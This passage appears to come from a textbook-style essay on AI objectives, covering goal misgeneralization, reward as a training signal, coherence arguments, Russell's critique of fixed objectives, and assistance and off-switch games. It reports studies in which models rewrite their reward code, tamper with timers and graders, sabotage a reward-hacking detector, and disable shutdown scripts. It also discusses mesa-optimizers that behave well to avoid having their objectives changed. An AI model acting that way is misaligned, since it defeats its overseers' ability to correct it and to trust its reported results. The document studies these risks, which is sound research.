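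More varied training can reduce goal misgeneralization, which fell sharply when just 2% of Langosco and colleagues' training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But the designer has to know which features to vary, and success rates alone can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the moved coin in 59% of levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 56%.

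Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is simpler than the intended one or provides more frequent feedback. More frequent feedback also explains why the simulated animal did better with a penalty for thirst. Designers can give an agent a substitute goal deliberately, but training can also produce one that nobody intended.

These experiments identify goals from behaviour. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues had considered trained systems that themselves search among options, comparing them by an explicitly represented objective. They call such a system a *mesa-optimizer*. Its objective may differ from the one used in training, just as evolution selected people for reproduction but they care more about food and love than about the number of their descendants. Hubinger and colleagues were most worried about a system that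 understands its training and behaves well to avoid having its objective changed. An agent could run past a coin by following a few simple habits, so that behaviour is not evidence of an internal search or of such a strategy.

### Does a trained agent pursue its reward?

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that the many researchers who expected a sufficiently capable agent to want reward itself confused what reward does during training with what the agent pursues. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to that action, such as those that recognize rubbish and guide the arm. If the robot later learns how the button works, it won't necessarily press it, because its training never rewarded thoughts about the button and pressing it might make the robot stop caring about rubbish.

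Some theorems guarantee that certain learning methods find the policy with the most reward. Turner objects that they require the agent to explore far more than a real one could. He argues that the same reasoning would imply that a person who learns from reward must become a drug addict. He also rejects the argument that, because training selects for high reward, it selects for agents that want reward. Training selects just as strongly, he says, for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the bin.

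Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment on Turner's essay. He argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task, so training should favour the first policy over time. The two policies earn the same only if the reward matches the task perfectly, which is an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of an AI trained on human ratings, which could almost always do slightly better by working out which answer would get the highest rating.

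Steven Byrnes partly defended Turner. An agent may come to want task completion from its first few successes, and if it is clever enough by then, it can avoid the experiences that would teach it to want reward instead. The outcome therefore depends on the order in which the agent learns things. Turner's argument is convincing against the idea that reward is the agent's goal by definition, but it is weaker as a prediction about language models. They have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. Turner has since accepted this point, though he still expects that ordinary training will not produce an agent whose main aim is reward.

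### Tampering and cheating in language models

An agent that wanted reward for its own sake would have a motive to alter its score. The textbook's rule that the performance standard must stay fixed does not by itself prevent this.

Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from flattering the user to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it access to its own reward code, which it rewrote in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. The low rate fits Turner's prediction, but the model did sometimes rewrite the code without ever being trained to do so.

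Gaming the task is much more common. In June 2025 METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reported that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in about 30% of its runs on one set of research tasks. In some cases it altered the timer that measured how fast its code ran or found the grader's stored answer. On a larger set of software tasks, the rate was below 1%. Researchers call both gaming and tampering *reward hacking*, and altering a timer falls between the two.

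Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) examined what else a model learns when it is rewarded for cheating. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program early so the tests appeared to pass. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where those tricks worked.

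The model learned to cheat, and it also behaved worse in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of runs. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on tasks that required it to act.

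One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It cheated as much as before, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The rewards and the tricks were the same both times, so the reward alone did not determine what the model learned. This supports Turner's view that training strengthens whatever produced an action, including how the model interpreted what it was doing. The researchers had taught the model the tricks and chosen tasks where they would work, so the experiment shows that this can happen but does not measure how often.

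### Does every rational agent have a utility function?

Russell and Norvig claim in the third edition of their textbook that any rational agent must behave *as if* it had a utility function whose expected value it tries to maximize. This follows almost automatically from the textbook's definition of rationality, under which an agent behaves as if the performance measure were its utility. The claim is more ambitious if "rational" means only "consistent", because it would then apply to any sufficiently competent system, whatever its designer intended.

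Supporters of the ambitious version usually cite von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. But it assumes an agent that can rank every pair of gambles and whose rankings meet the theorem's other conditions. It does not prove that a competent agent has to be like this, or specify what counts as an outcome.

*Coherence Arguments Do Not Entail Goal-Directed Behavior* (Rohin Shah, 2018) addresses the second gap. If an outcome can be an entire history of the world, then any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to every history in which it makes exactly the twitches it does make, and 0 to all others. We therefore cannot predict what an agent will do from the claim that it maximizes *some* utility function.

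To get a prediction, one has to restrict the utility function, for instance to simple functions of how the world ends up. Langosco and colleagues do something similar when they define goal misgeneralization by asking whether an agent's behaviour is more probable if the agent is pursuing some plausible reward than if it is a device following fixed rules. By that standard, an observer can be wrong to say that a system has a goal.

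Elliott Thornley's *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) addresses the other gap. Thornley argues that no theorem proves that an agent must maximize expected utility or else end up with something worse, by its own standards, than it could have had. Writers on AI risk had often said that such theorems exist. He focuses on *completeness*, the condition that the agent can compare any two options.

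Suppose an agent has no preference between a holiday in Rome and one in Oslo. The two are not exactly equal in value, because adding $50 to the Rome trip would not make it better than Oslo. If the agent starts with Rome plus $50, it might swap that for Oslo and then swap Oslo for Rome without the money, losing $50. Thornley points out that the agent can avoid this by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. This rule blocks the second swap without giving the agent a preference between the cities.

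In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson defends completeness using the principle that what it is rational to choose now depends only on the options that remain. This principle forbids rules that take account of options the agent has passed up. Thornley sees no reason why a competent agent should obey it, and he seems to be right about artificial agents that can easily store their past choices.

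John Wentworth and David Lorell gave a different reply in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which concerns choices under uncertainty. Suppose an agent values speed and comfort but has no exchange rate between them. It will receive one of two offers with equal probability: gain 10 units of speed and lose 1 of comfort, or gain 10 units of comfort and lose 1 of speed. If it judges the offer only when it arrives, it may refuse either one. If it commits in advance to accept either, it gains an average of 4.5 units of each. An agent that makes such commitments will act as if it had an exchange rate.

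This is a stronger argument for utility functions than the holiday example, but it doesn't require the agent to use the same exchange rate for every set of offers. Checking thousands of choices for consistency also takes computing time that an agent might use better elsewhere. A competent agent therefore has some reason to be consistent, but it doesn't need a single fixed utility function. Thornley has since proposed using this freedom to train agents to have no preference between being shut down sooner and later, so that they have no reason to use resources to prevent shutdown.

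## The case against fixed objectives

Twenty-five years after the first edition of their textbook, Russell and Norvig named its approach the *standard model* and argued against it. In the standard model, people supply a fixed objective and the machine optimizes it. They point out that the approach extends well beyond AI, since control theorists minimize cost functions and economists maximize utility. They credit it with guiding AI research from the start, but write that "it is probably not the right model in the long run". In their second chapter, they still define a rational agent by a given performance measure, but now warn that "we might put the wrong purpose into the machine".

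### From Wiener to the fourth edition

The warning about purposes comes from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the belief that only what people put into a machine can come out of it. A checkers program that learned from past games could already beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Wiener imagined a similar machine that learned from war games when to launch missiles. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive.

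He compared such machines to the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw". A father wishes for £200, and an official arrives from the factory where his son works. The machinery has killed the son, and the company is sending £200 as consolation.

Wiener concluded that if a machine acts too fast for us to intervene, we should be sure it has the purpose we really desire. The textbook quotes a shortened version that omits the condition about speed, which mattered a good deal to him. In one of his examples, a factory programmed for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner by making unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Counting the bottles every week would have prevented the bankruptcy.

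In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that unless its designers took special care, even a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown and try to acquire resources, because both would help it win. The textbook's third edition, published the following year, mentioned such worries mainly as other people's opinions.

Russell made the case in a November 2014 comment on an essay by Jaron Lanier on the website Edge. He wrote that the danger was machines making very good decisions, as judged by a utility function that might not match human values, rather than machines becoming conscious. He wanted the field to change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence provably aligned with human values. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) set out the argument for general readers, and the fourth edition of the textbook appeared about six months later. Although the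 textbook now defines an AI system more broadly, Russell and Norvig admit that almost all its technical material still belongs to the standard model.

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* calls the danger of giving a machine the wrong objective the *King Midas problem*. In Greek legend, Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and regretted it when he touched his food, his drink and his family. A footnote in the book suggests that he should have included an "undo" button and a "pause" button in his wish.

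In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls the standard model "a mistake" that comes from applying to machines a definition of intelligence that suits people. People who act rationally pursue their own objectives, but a machine pursues whatever objective someone gave it. Russell keeps the idea of rationality and in effect applies it to the people who deploy such a machine. He argues that deploying it is not rational if there is a significant chance that its objective differs from theirs. He also keeps the standard model as a special case, for tasks where people can state everything relevant that they want.

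### The argument in four steps

Critics of fixed objectives argue that people can seldom state their objectives completely. A self-driving car told to "reach the destination safely" would stay in the garage if it put safety above everything, because every journey carries some risk. As with the textbook's taxi, the designer has to settle the trade-offs, including how far the car may annoy other drivers. The problem can arise even in chess, where the rules define winning. Russell and Norvig note that a program able to act beyond the board might blackmail its opponent or hijack extra computing power. In 1561 the chess writer Ruy López similarly advised players to place the board so that the sun shone in the opponent's eyes.

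The machine also tends to push whatever its objective omits to an extreme. Russell's 2014 comment considers a system that optimizes a function of $n$ variables when its objective depends on only $k$ of them. The system will often set the other variables to extreme values, because using resources on them does not improve its objective.

The third step is that more capable machines do this more thoroughly. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt found support for this in 2022 by training agents of different sizes on deliberately flawed rewards. In a traffic simulation, they rewarded high average speed when the real aim was short journeys. A more capable controller learned to block an on-ramp, so that cars on the highway moved fast while others waited to join it. The pattern is common but not universal. That same year, Leo Gao and colleagues trained language models against an imperfect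 substitute for a judge's ratings. Further optimization eventually made the answers worse, but the decline was no greater for a model with five times as many parameters.

Finally, a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. Russell argues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* that the machine needs no wish to live, only the knowledge that it will fail at its task if someone shuts it down. If it acted on this reason, people could not use the obvious remedy for the first three problems, which is to stop the machine and correct its objective.

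### A theorem about neglected variables

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell made the second step precise in "Consequences of Misaligned AI" (2020). They describe the world by $L$ attributes and assume a person always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point the machine can increase one only by reducing another. The machine's reward depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps finding ways to raise that reward.

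They prove that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the machine could reduce it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute included in its objective. They also give a necessary and sufficient condition for the person's utility to fall without limit, whichever attributes the designer left out. Roughly, each attribute must be so essential that no amount of the others can make up for losing it.

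Suppose a person values two goods, $x$ and $y$, with $x+y=10$ and true utility $\ln x+\ln y$. The designer rewards the machine only for $x$, and the machine starts with little of it:

| $x$ (the machine's reward) | $y$ | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |
| 9.9999 | 0.0001 | −6.91 |

The reward rises all the way down the table. At first the person benefits too, so the reward would seem to work in early tests. After the even split, every further gain in $x$ hurts the person, and the last tiny improvements do the most damage.

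The severity of the outcome depends on the assumptions. If true utility were $\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}$, the person would still be best off with an even split, worth 4.47, but losing all of $y$ would only lower the total to 3.16. If $x$ and $y$ did not compete for resources, the machine would gain nothing by reducing $y$. The theorem therefore shows that an incomplete objective *can* be disastrous and identifies when. It does not show how many real objectives omit something essential, or how many machines could optimize hard enough to exhaust it.

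### Do recommender systems change their users?

Russell's main present-day example is the software that selects posts and videos on social media. In *Human Compatible* he argues that an algorithm rewarded for clicks can both learn what people like and change them so that their clicks become easier to predict. He suggests that people with extreme political views may be more predictable. Russell writes as though this had already happened, "with disastrous consequences for democratic systems".

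The mechanism requires an algorithm that accounts for later clicks. An algorithm that treats each recommendation as a separate episode gains nothing from changing a user's tastes, though it might still change them by accident. Google researchers reported in 2019 testing reinforcement learning for longer-term engagement on YouTube, so the mechanism is at least technically possible.

Recommenders have also learned to change users' views in simulations. Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2021) trained a simple recommender on simulated users whose views shifted with what they saw. It learned to polarize them with its early recommendations, which made its later ones more successful. Micah Carroll, Russell and colleagues (2022) found a similar incentive in their own simulations. But in both cases the researchers had built the users to be changeable, so the results don't establish how much a real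 feed changes real people.

The largest field experiments found little effect on political attitudes. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users around the 2020 American election. For three months, a randomly chosen group saw posts in chronological order instead of the usual algorithmic selection. They spent much less time on the platforms, but their political polarization did not change significantly. In a companion experiment on about 23,000 Facebook users, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut content from like-minded sources by about a third and found no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes.

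These results are evidence against large, quick effects, but three months may be too short to undo years of exposure. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta, which owns both platforms, took emergency measures against misinformation during the Guess experiment, so the algorithmic feed in that comparison was not the usual one.

Experiments on X, formerly Twitter, found more of an effect. Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved some of users' political opinions to the right, but switching the other way had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after it was turned off. If so, experiments that only turn an algorithm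 off will miss part of its influence. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users before the 2024 election. Users' feelings towards the other party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale when these posts were moved down, and cooled by about as much when they were moved up.

Evidence also suggests that engagement is a poor measure of what users want. In 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users about posts that Twitter's algorithm had selected for them and posts from their chronological feeds. Among the political posts, 62% of those selected by the algorithm expressed anger, compared with 52% of those from the chronological feeds, and users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm selected.

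Recommenders are therefore a good example of systems whose objectives omit something people care about, and their selections can affect opinions. The distinctive part of Russell's claim is that the algorithms change people because this makes them easier to predict, and none of these experiments tests that. To settle it, researchers would need to know what the platforms' systems optimize and over what period.

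### Designers can revise the objective

Companies almost never leave an objective unchanged. YouTube changed its main measure from views to watch time in 2012, because misleading titles attracted clicks, and later added surveys of viewers' satisfaction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own model supports this practice by showing that a person who can stop the machine and update its reward often enough can avoid the disaster. In the worked case, an owner who switched the machine off at $x=5$ would get the best possible result. On this view, critics of the standard model assume that the designer never checks the results.

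Russell and Norvig argue that a deployed system with the wrong objective does damage before anyone corrects it, and that a more intelligent system does more damage. They agree that in a laboratory one can reset the system, correct the objective and try again. Revising an objective can also go wrong. In 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, but its own researchers found that the change rewarded outrage, according to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021.

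Revising a machine's objective works when the harm shows up early, people can undo it, and neither the machine nor anyone who profits from it blocks the change. Most software so far has met those conditions well enough, which is a fair defence of the standard model's record. That defence is weaker for machines that act faster than people can check, as Wiener feared, or that have a reason to avoid correction.

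### Narrow systems may be enough

In "Reframing Superintelligence" (2019), K. Eric Drexler questions whether anyone needs a single machine with a broad, long-term objective. He expects advanced AI to take the form of many *services*, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One might design a bridge, another check the design and a third estimate the cost of building it. Together they could do whatever a general-purpose agent could, including developing better AI, while people decided which results to use.

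Bounds limit the harm from an incomplete objective. If the machine in the worked case started from the even split and could move only one unit from $y$ to $x$, true utility would drop only from 3.22 to 3.18.

But a narrow task can still have a harmful objective. A recommender has one job, and it affects opinion by doing that job for millions of people. People may also prefer to build general-purpose AI, which Russell argues would be worth far more than a collection of narrow systems. He calculates that raising everyone on Earth to the living standard of the 88th percentile in the United States would increase world output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, a gain with a present value of $13.5 quadrillion. Drexler could reply that services would earn the same money, and Russell's figure doesn't show otherwise. Drexler's proposal seems safer if companies adopt it, but they will be tempted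 to join services into systems that pursue longer tasks with less supervision.

### The 2019 debate on self-preservation

In September 2019 Yann LeCun, who had led AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator" in *Scientific American*. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Evolution gave animals survival instincts, they wrote, but AI systems did not evolve that way and will not have such instincts unless someone builds them in. They were more worried about people using AI as a weapon.

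Russell replied in a discussion on LeCun's Facebook page. He described a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off, but the robot can press a button that disables that person. If the coffee is worth 1 point and the chance of a shutdown on the way is 1%, the robot's expected reward is 0.99 points if it ignores the button. If it presses the button first, with no penalty for doing so, its expected reward is 1 point. Pressing the button is therefore the best plan, even though the calculation involves no instinct or emotion.

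LeCun answered that designers would add terms to the objective to rule out such behaviour, much as laws and education restrain people, and that they would have to be really incompetent to build a machine without a way to add more later. He also expected that a specialized machine could defeat a general one that went wrong. A penalty of 10 points for disabling the person removes the robot's incentive to press the button, since its expected score would then be −9. But suppose the robot can keep the person from reaching the switch by locking the door behind it, and loses only 0.001 points for doing so. Its expected score is then 0.999, which is still higher than 0.99, so the designer has to anticipate locked doors as well.

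Russell used the fossil-fuel industry as an analogy for objectives that nobody could patch completely. People created corporations to pursue profit and can in principle change the rules, but the industry has been good at preventing such changes.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks also objects that a program could not be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding that it was causing problems for people. Russell replies that the program might understand this but would have no reason to avoid the problems if its objective left them out. He says that making a self-driving car a better driver will not make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

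Russell's calculation is correct for a machine that plans well, knows about the off switch and can easily prevent its use. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues generalized the point by proving that in many simple environments, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. LeCun and Zador are right that a machine need not behave this way. Designers may build one that doesn't plan so far ahead, and training may not produce a system that pursues its reward. Their argument about evolution is weaker, since Russell's robot would avoid shutdown without any evolved instincts.

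Some experimental evidence has appeared since. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit organization, gave language models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that a script would shut the computer down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. The experiment shows that such behaviour can arise without anyone building it in, but it doesn't establish why the model did it. The model may have reasoned as Russell's robot does, or it may have learned in training to get past obstacles.

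### Wrong objectives or fixed ones?

The last objection is that the machines in all of Russell's examples go wrong because their objectives are wrong, not because they are fixed. A machine with the right fixed objective would do exactly what people want, so the remedy would be to write better objectives. A designer who is unsure what people want can already use decision theory to average over the possibilities and give the machine the result.

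Russell agrees that averaging works if the machine can never learn any more about what people want. It fails if further evidence is available. Suppose the taxi's new passenger is equally likely to prefer a fast ride or a gentle one, with these utilities:

| | Prefers fast | Prefers gentle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drive fast** | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| **Drive gently** | 0 | 8 | 4 |

A taxi that optimizes the averages will drive gently, for an expected utility of 4. It has no reason to ask the passenger, because no answer could change the numbers it is optimizing. A taxi that keeps the two possibilities separate can ask, losing 1 point for bothering the passenger, and then drive as the passenger prefers. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 8.

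Critics could correctly say that the second taxi still has a fixed objective, which is to give this passenger the ride he or she wants, so the dispute is partly about words. The practical difference is that what this objective requires depends on the passenger's preferences, which the taxi has to find out while it is working. Russell proposes building machines of the second kind.

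## Machines that are uncertain about the objective

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposed three principles for building machines that work for people's objectives without knowing in advance what they are:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

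Behaviour includes whatever people do, say or write, so an instruction is evidence about their preferences, and so is reaching for an off switch.

A rational agent still takes the action that it can expect to do best on the performance measure. However, only the person now knows what the measure is, and the machine has to infer it. If $\theta$ is one possible set of preferences and $U_\theta$ the utility function that goes with it, the expected utility of action $a$ given evidence $e$ becomes

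$$EU(a)=\sum_{\theta}P(\theta\mid e)\sum_{s}P(s\mid a,e)\,U_\theta(s)$$

Percepts are now evidence about the person as well as the world. If a passenger grips the door handle on a bend, for example, the taxi should assign a higher probability to her preferring a gentle ride.

The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook has a section on unknown preferences in its chapter on simple decisions, introduces assistance games in its chapter on multiagent decisions, and covers ways to infer preferences from behaviour in its chapter on reinforcement learning.

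### The assistance game

*Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Russell proposed in 1998, infers the reward someone is pursuing from their behavior. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) explains why this is not enough to make a robot helpful. A robot that watches its owner every morning will learn that she wants coffee, but it should not start wanting coffee for itself. Making the owner's reward the robot's objective easily fixes this. A harder problem is that the method assumes she acts as if the robot weren't there. Someone who wanted to teach the robot would make coffee less efficiently, stopping to explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is.

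They therefore model the person and the robot as two players in a game, now usually called an *assistance game*:

$$M=\langle S,\{A^H,A^R\},T,\{\Theta,R\},P_0,\gamma\rangle$$

- $S$ is the set of world states, and $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions open to the person and the robot.
- $T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R)$ is the probability that the two players' actions lead from state $s$ to state $s'$.
- $\Theta$ is the set of possible preferences, and $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$ is the reward if the preferences are $\theta$.
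- $P_0(s_0,\theta)$ is the probability of each combination of starting state and preferences, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

The game starts with a random draw from $P_0$. Both players see the state, but only the person sees $\theta$. At each step, they choose their actions, see what the other did, and earn the same reward. The robot must choose its actions based on the states and actions it has observed. Because the reward is shared, the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although the game doesn't reward teaching or learning separately.

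Finding the best joint policy for two agents with separate information is usually NEXP-complete. In an assistance game, the only private information is $\theta$, the human's preferences, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this reduces the problem to a single-agent POMDP. Each hidden state combines a world state with a set of preferences, so 100 world states and 10 possible sets of preferences make 1,000 hidden states. The robot can then act optimally using only the current world state and its belief about $\theta$.

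The POMDP is still hard to solve because, at each step, the planner has to choose a rule that specifies the person's action for every possible $\theta$. With 3 actions and 10 possible preferences, there are 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 such rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the person has full information to reduce the complexity by an exponential factor. Its method also works for people who are not perfectly rational.

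### Paperclips and staples

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a person values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$. The robot considers every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta=0.49$, so the person slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples. The robot would conclude that she prefers staples, but not by how much, and would make 90 more. If she makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each:

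| Person makes | Value of her items | Value of the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.10 on the robot's. For any $\theta$, making two staples leads to a total of $92(1-\theta)$, and making one of each leads to 51. The two totals are equal at $\theta=41/92$, or about 0.45. The same calculation for two paperclips gives $\theta=51/92$, or about 0.55, so she should make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between these values. A person who ignored the robot would have a reason to make one of each only at exactly $\theta=0.5$.

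The robot should therefore take "one of each" to mean that the two goods are worth about the same to her. Teaching adds little in this game, only 0.27 to a total of 69 when averaged over all values of $\theta$.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested teaching in a simulation where a person steers a robot around a grid and the robot then continues alone. A person who ignored the robot's need to learn went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, while a teacher also visited the other valuable areas, so the robot learned more about what she wanted. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, teaching did better on all three measures. The robot learned best when it assumed the person was good at choosing paths but not perfect. If it assumed perfection, too many different preferences would lead to the same path.

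No real people took part. The theory also finds the best *pair* of policies, but a designer can program only the robot. A real person might make one of each out of habit, and a robot that expected her to be teaching it would misread her choice.

### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed objective can have a reason to disable its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the objective removes that reason. In the game, a robot is considering an action that would have utility $U$ for a person. She knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act without consulting her, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

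A rational person allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative, so waiting yields the larger of $U$ and 0. The robot's three options are therefore worth:

$$\text{act: }E[U]\qquad \text{switch off: }0\qquad \text{wait: }E[\max(U,0)]$$

Since $\max(U,0)$ is never less than $U$ or 0, waiting is at least as good as either alternative. It is strictly better if the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative.

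Suppose there is an 80% chance that $U=10$ and a 20% chance that $U=-20$. The expected value of acting is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot waits for the human to decide, she allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The gain of 4 is the value of the information in her decision.

The result depends on that information. If a lightning strike had an even chance of shutting the robot down, regardless of $U$, waiting would be worth only 2, and the robot should act at once. A robot that treats the person as a random hazard will reason about her the same way.

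The incentive to wait also shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If the chance of the bad outcome were 1%, acting would be worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9. If the robot were certain that $U=10$, acting and waiting would be worth the same, and even a slight chance that the person would press the switch by mistake would make acting better.

### When the person makes mistakes

To allow for errors, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the person lets the robot go ahead with probability

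$$\pi(U)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how error-prone she is. At 0 she never errs, and as it grows without limit her choice approaches a coin toss. For any value in between, she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In the example above, acting at once is still worth 4, but the value of waiting depends on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Chance she allows the good action | Chance she allows the bad action | Value of waiting |
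|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 8.0 |
| 5 | 88% | 2% | 7.0 |
| 10 | 73% | 12% | 5.4 |
| 20 | 62% | 27% | 3.9 |
| No limit | 50% | 50% | 2.0 |

The robot should therefore wait for someone who makes a fair number of mistakes, but at $\beta=20$ it does slightly better to bypass her.

If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting over the better alternative is

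$$\Delta=\sigma^2E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

The slope $\pi'$ measures how strongly her approval depends on $U$, and $C$ is the event that she overrides what the robot would otherwise have done. The first term is the benefit of her knowledge, and this benefit grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if her overrides were random.

Machines should not always defer to humans. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch, because the car's objective is clear and the toddler's decision would carry almost no information.

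If a designer made a robot extremely uncertain about the objective to try to guarantee that it defers to people, the robot would ignore what it already knows and be less useful, especially if it had many actions to choose from. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

The basic result also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about $U$. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lets the person send the robot a message and finds that she has no incentive to lie.

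### A written objective as evidence

People often tell machines what they want by writing a reward function. By Russell's third principle, writing that function is also behaviour from which a machine can infer preferences. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for making this inference. Whereas Singh and colleagues had asked which reward a designer should give to a limited agent, this paper treats the designer as limited, because she cannot foresee every situation.

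"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer called Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it only on maps with those two kinds of terrain. After she deploys it, the robot encounters lava, which her reward function does not penalize. If the robot takes that function literally, it may drive straight through the lava.

Inverse reward design assumes that Alice chose a reward that works well *where she tested it*. Let $\tilde r$ be the reward she wrote, $r^*$ the one she intended and $\tilde M$ the test environment. Then

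$$P(\tilde r\mid r^*,\tilde M)\propto e^{\beta V}$$

where $V$ is how well the behaviour that $\tilde r$ produces in $\tilde M$ scores on $r^*$. In this formula, a higher $\beta$ means a *better* designer. The robot applies Bayes' rule to work back from the reward Alice wrote to the ones she might have intended.

Suppose the robot considers −10, 0 and +10 equally likely values for crossing lava before it reads Alice's reward function. All three would have produced the same behaviour on her maps, so her function gives the robot no reason to favour any of them. The robot should be confident about dirt and grass but still uncertain about lava.

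This uncertainty alone does not protect the robot. If a shortcut across the lava saves 3 points of travel time, the average value of taking it is +3, and a robot that maximizes expected reward will take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a cautious planner that judges routes by the worst plausible reward. With this planner, the robot goes around the lava because the shortcut could lose 10 points and save only 3.

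"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method on simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The robot encountered lava less often when it used inverse reward design than when it took the written reward literally. In another version, two sensors agreed about the terrain in training but not on the test maps, where one identified lava as the target and the other as grass. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognized.

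The researchers also replaced the robot's direct information about terrain types with 50-number sensor readings. The method still helped, but all the robots did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

The experiment shows that a robot can avoid a danger its designer forgot, but the worlds were tiny and the designer was simulated. The cautious planner would also avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold. The researchers suggest having the robot ask its designer about such cases, which seems better than avoiding everything new.

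### Learning while helping

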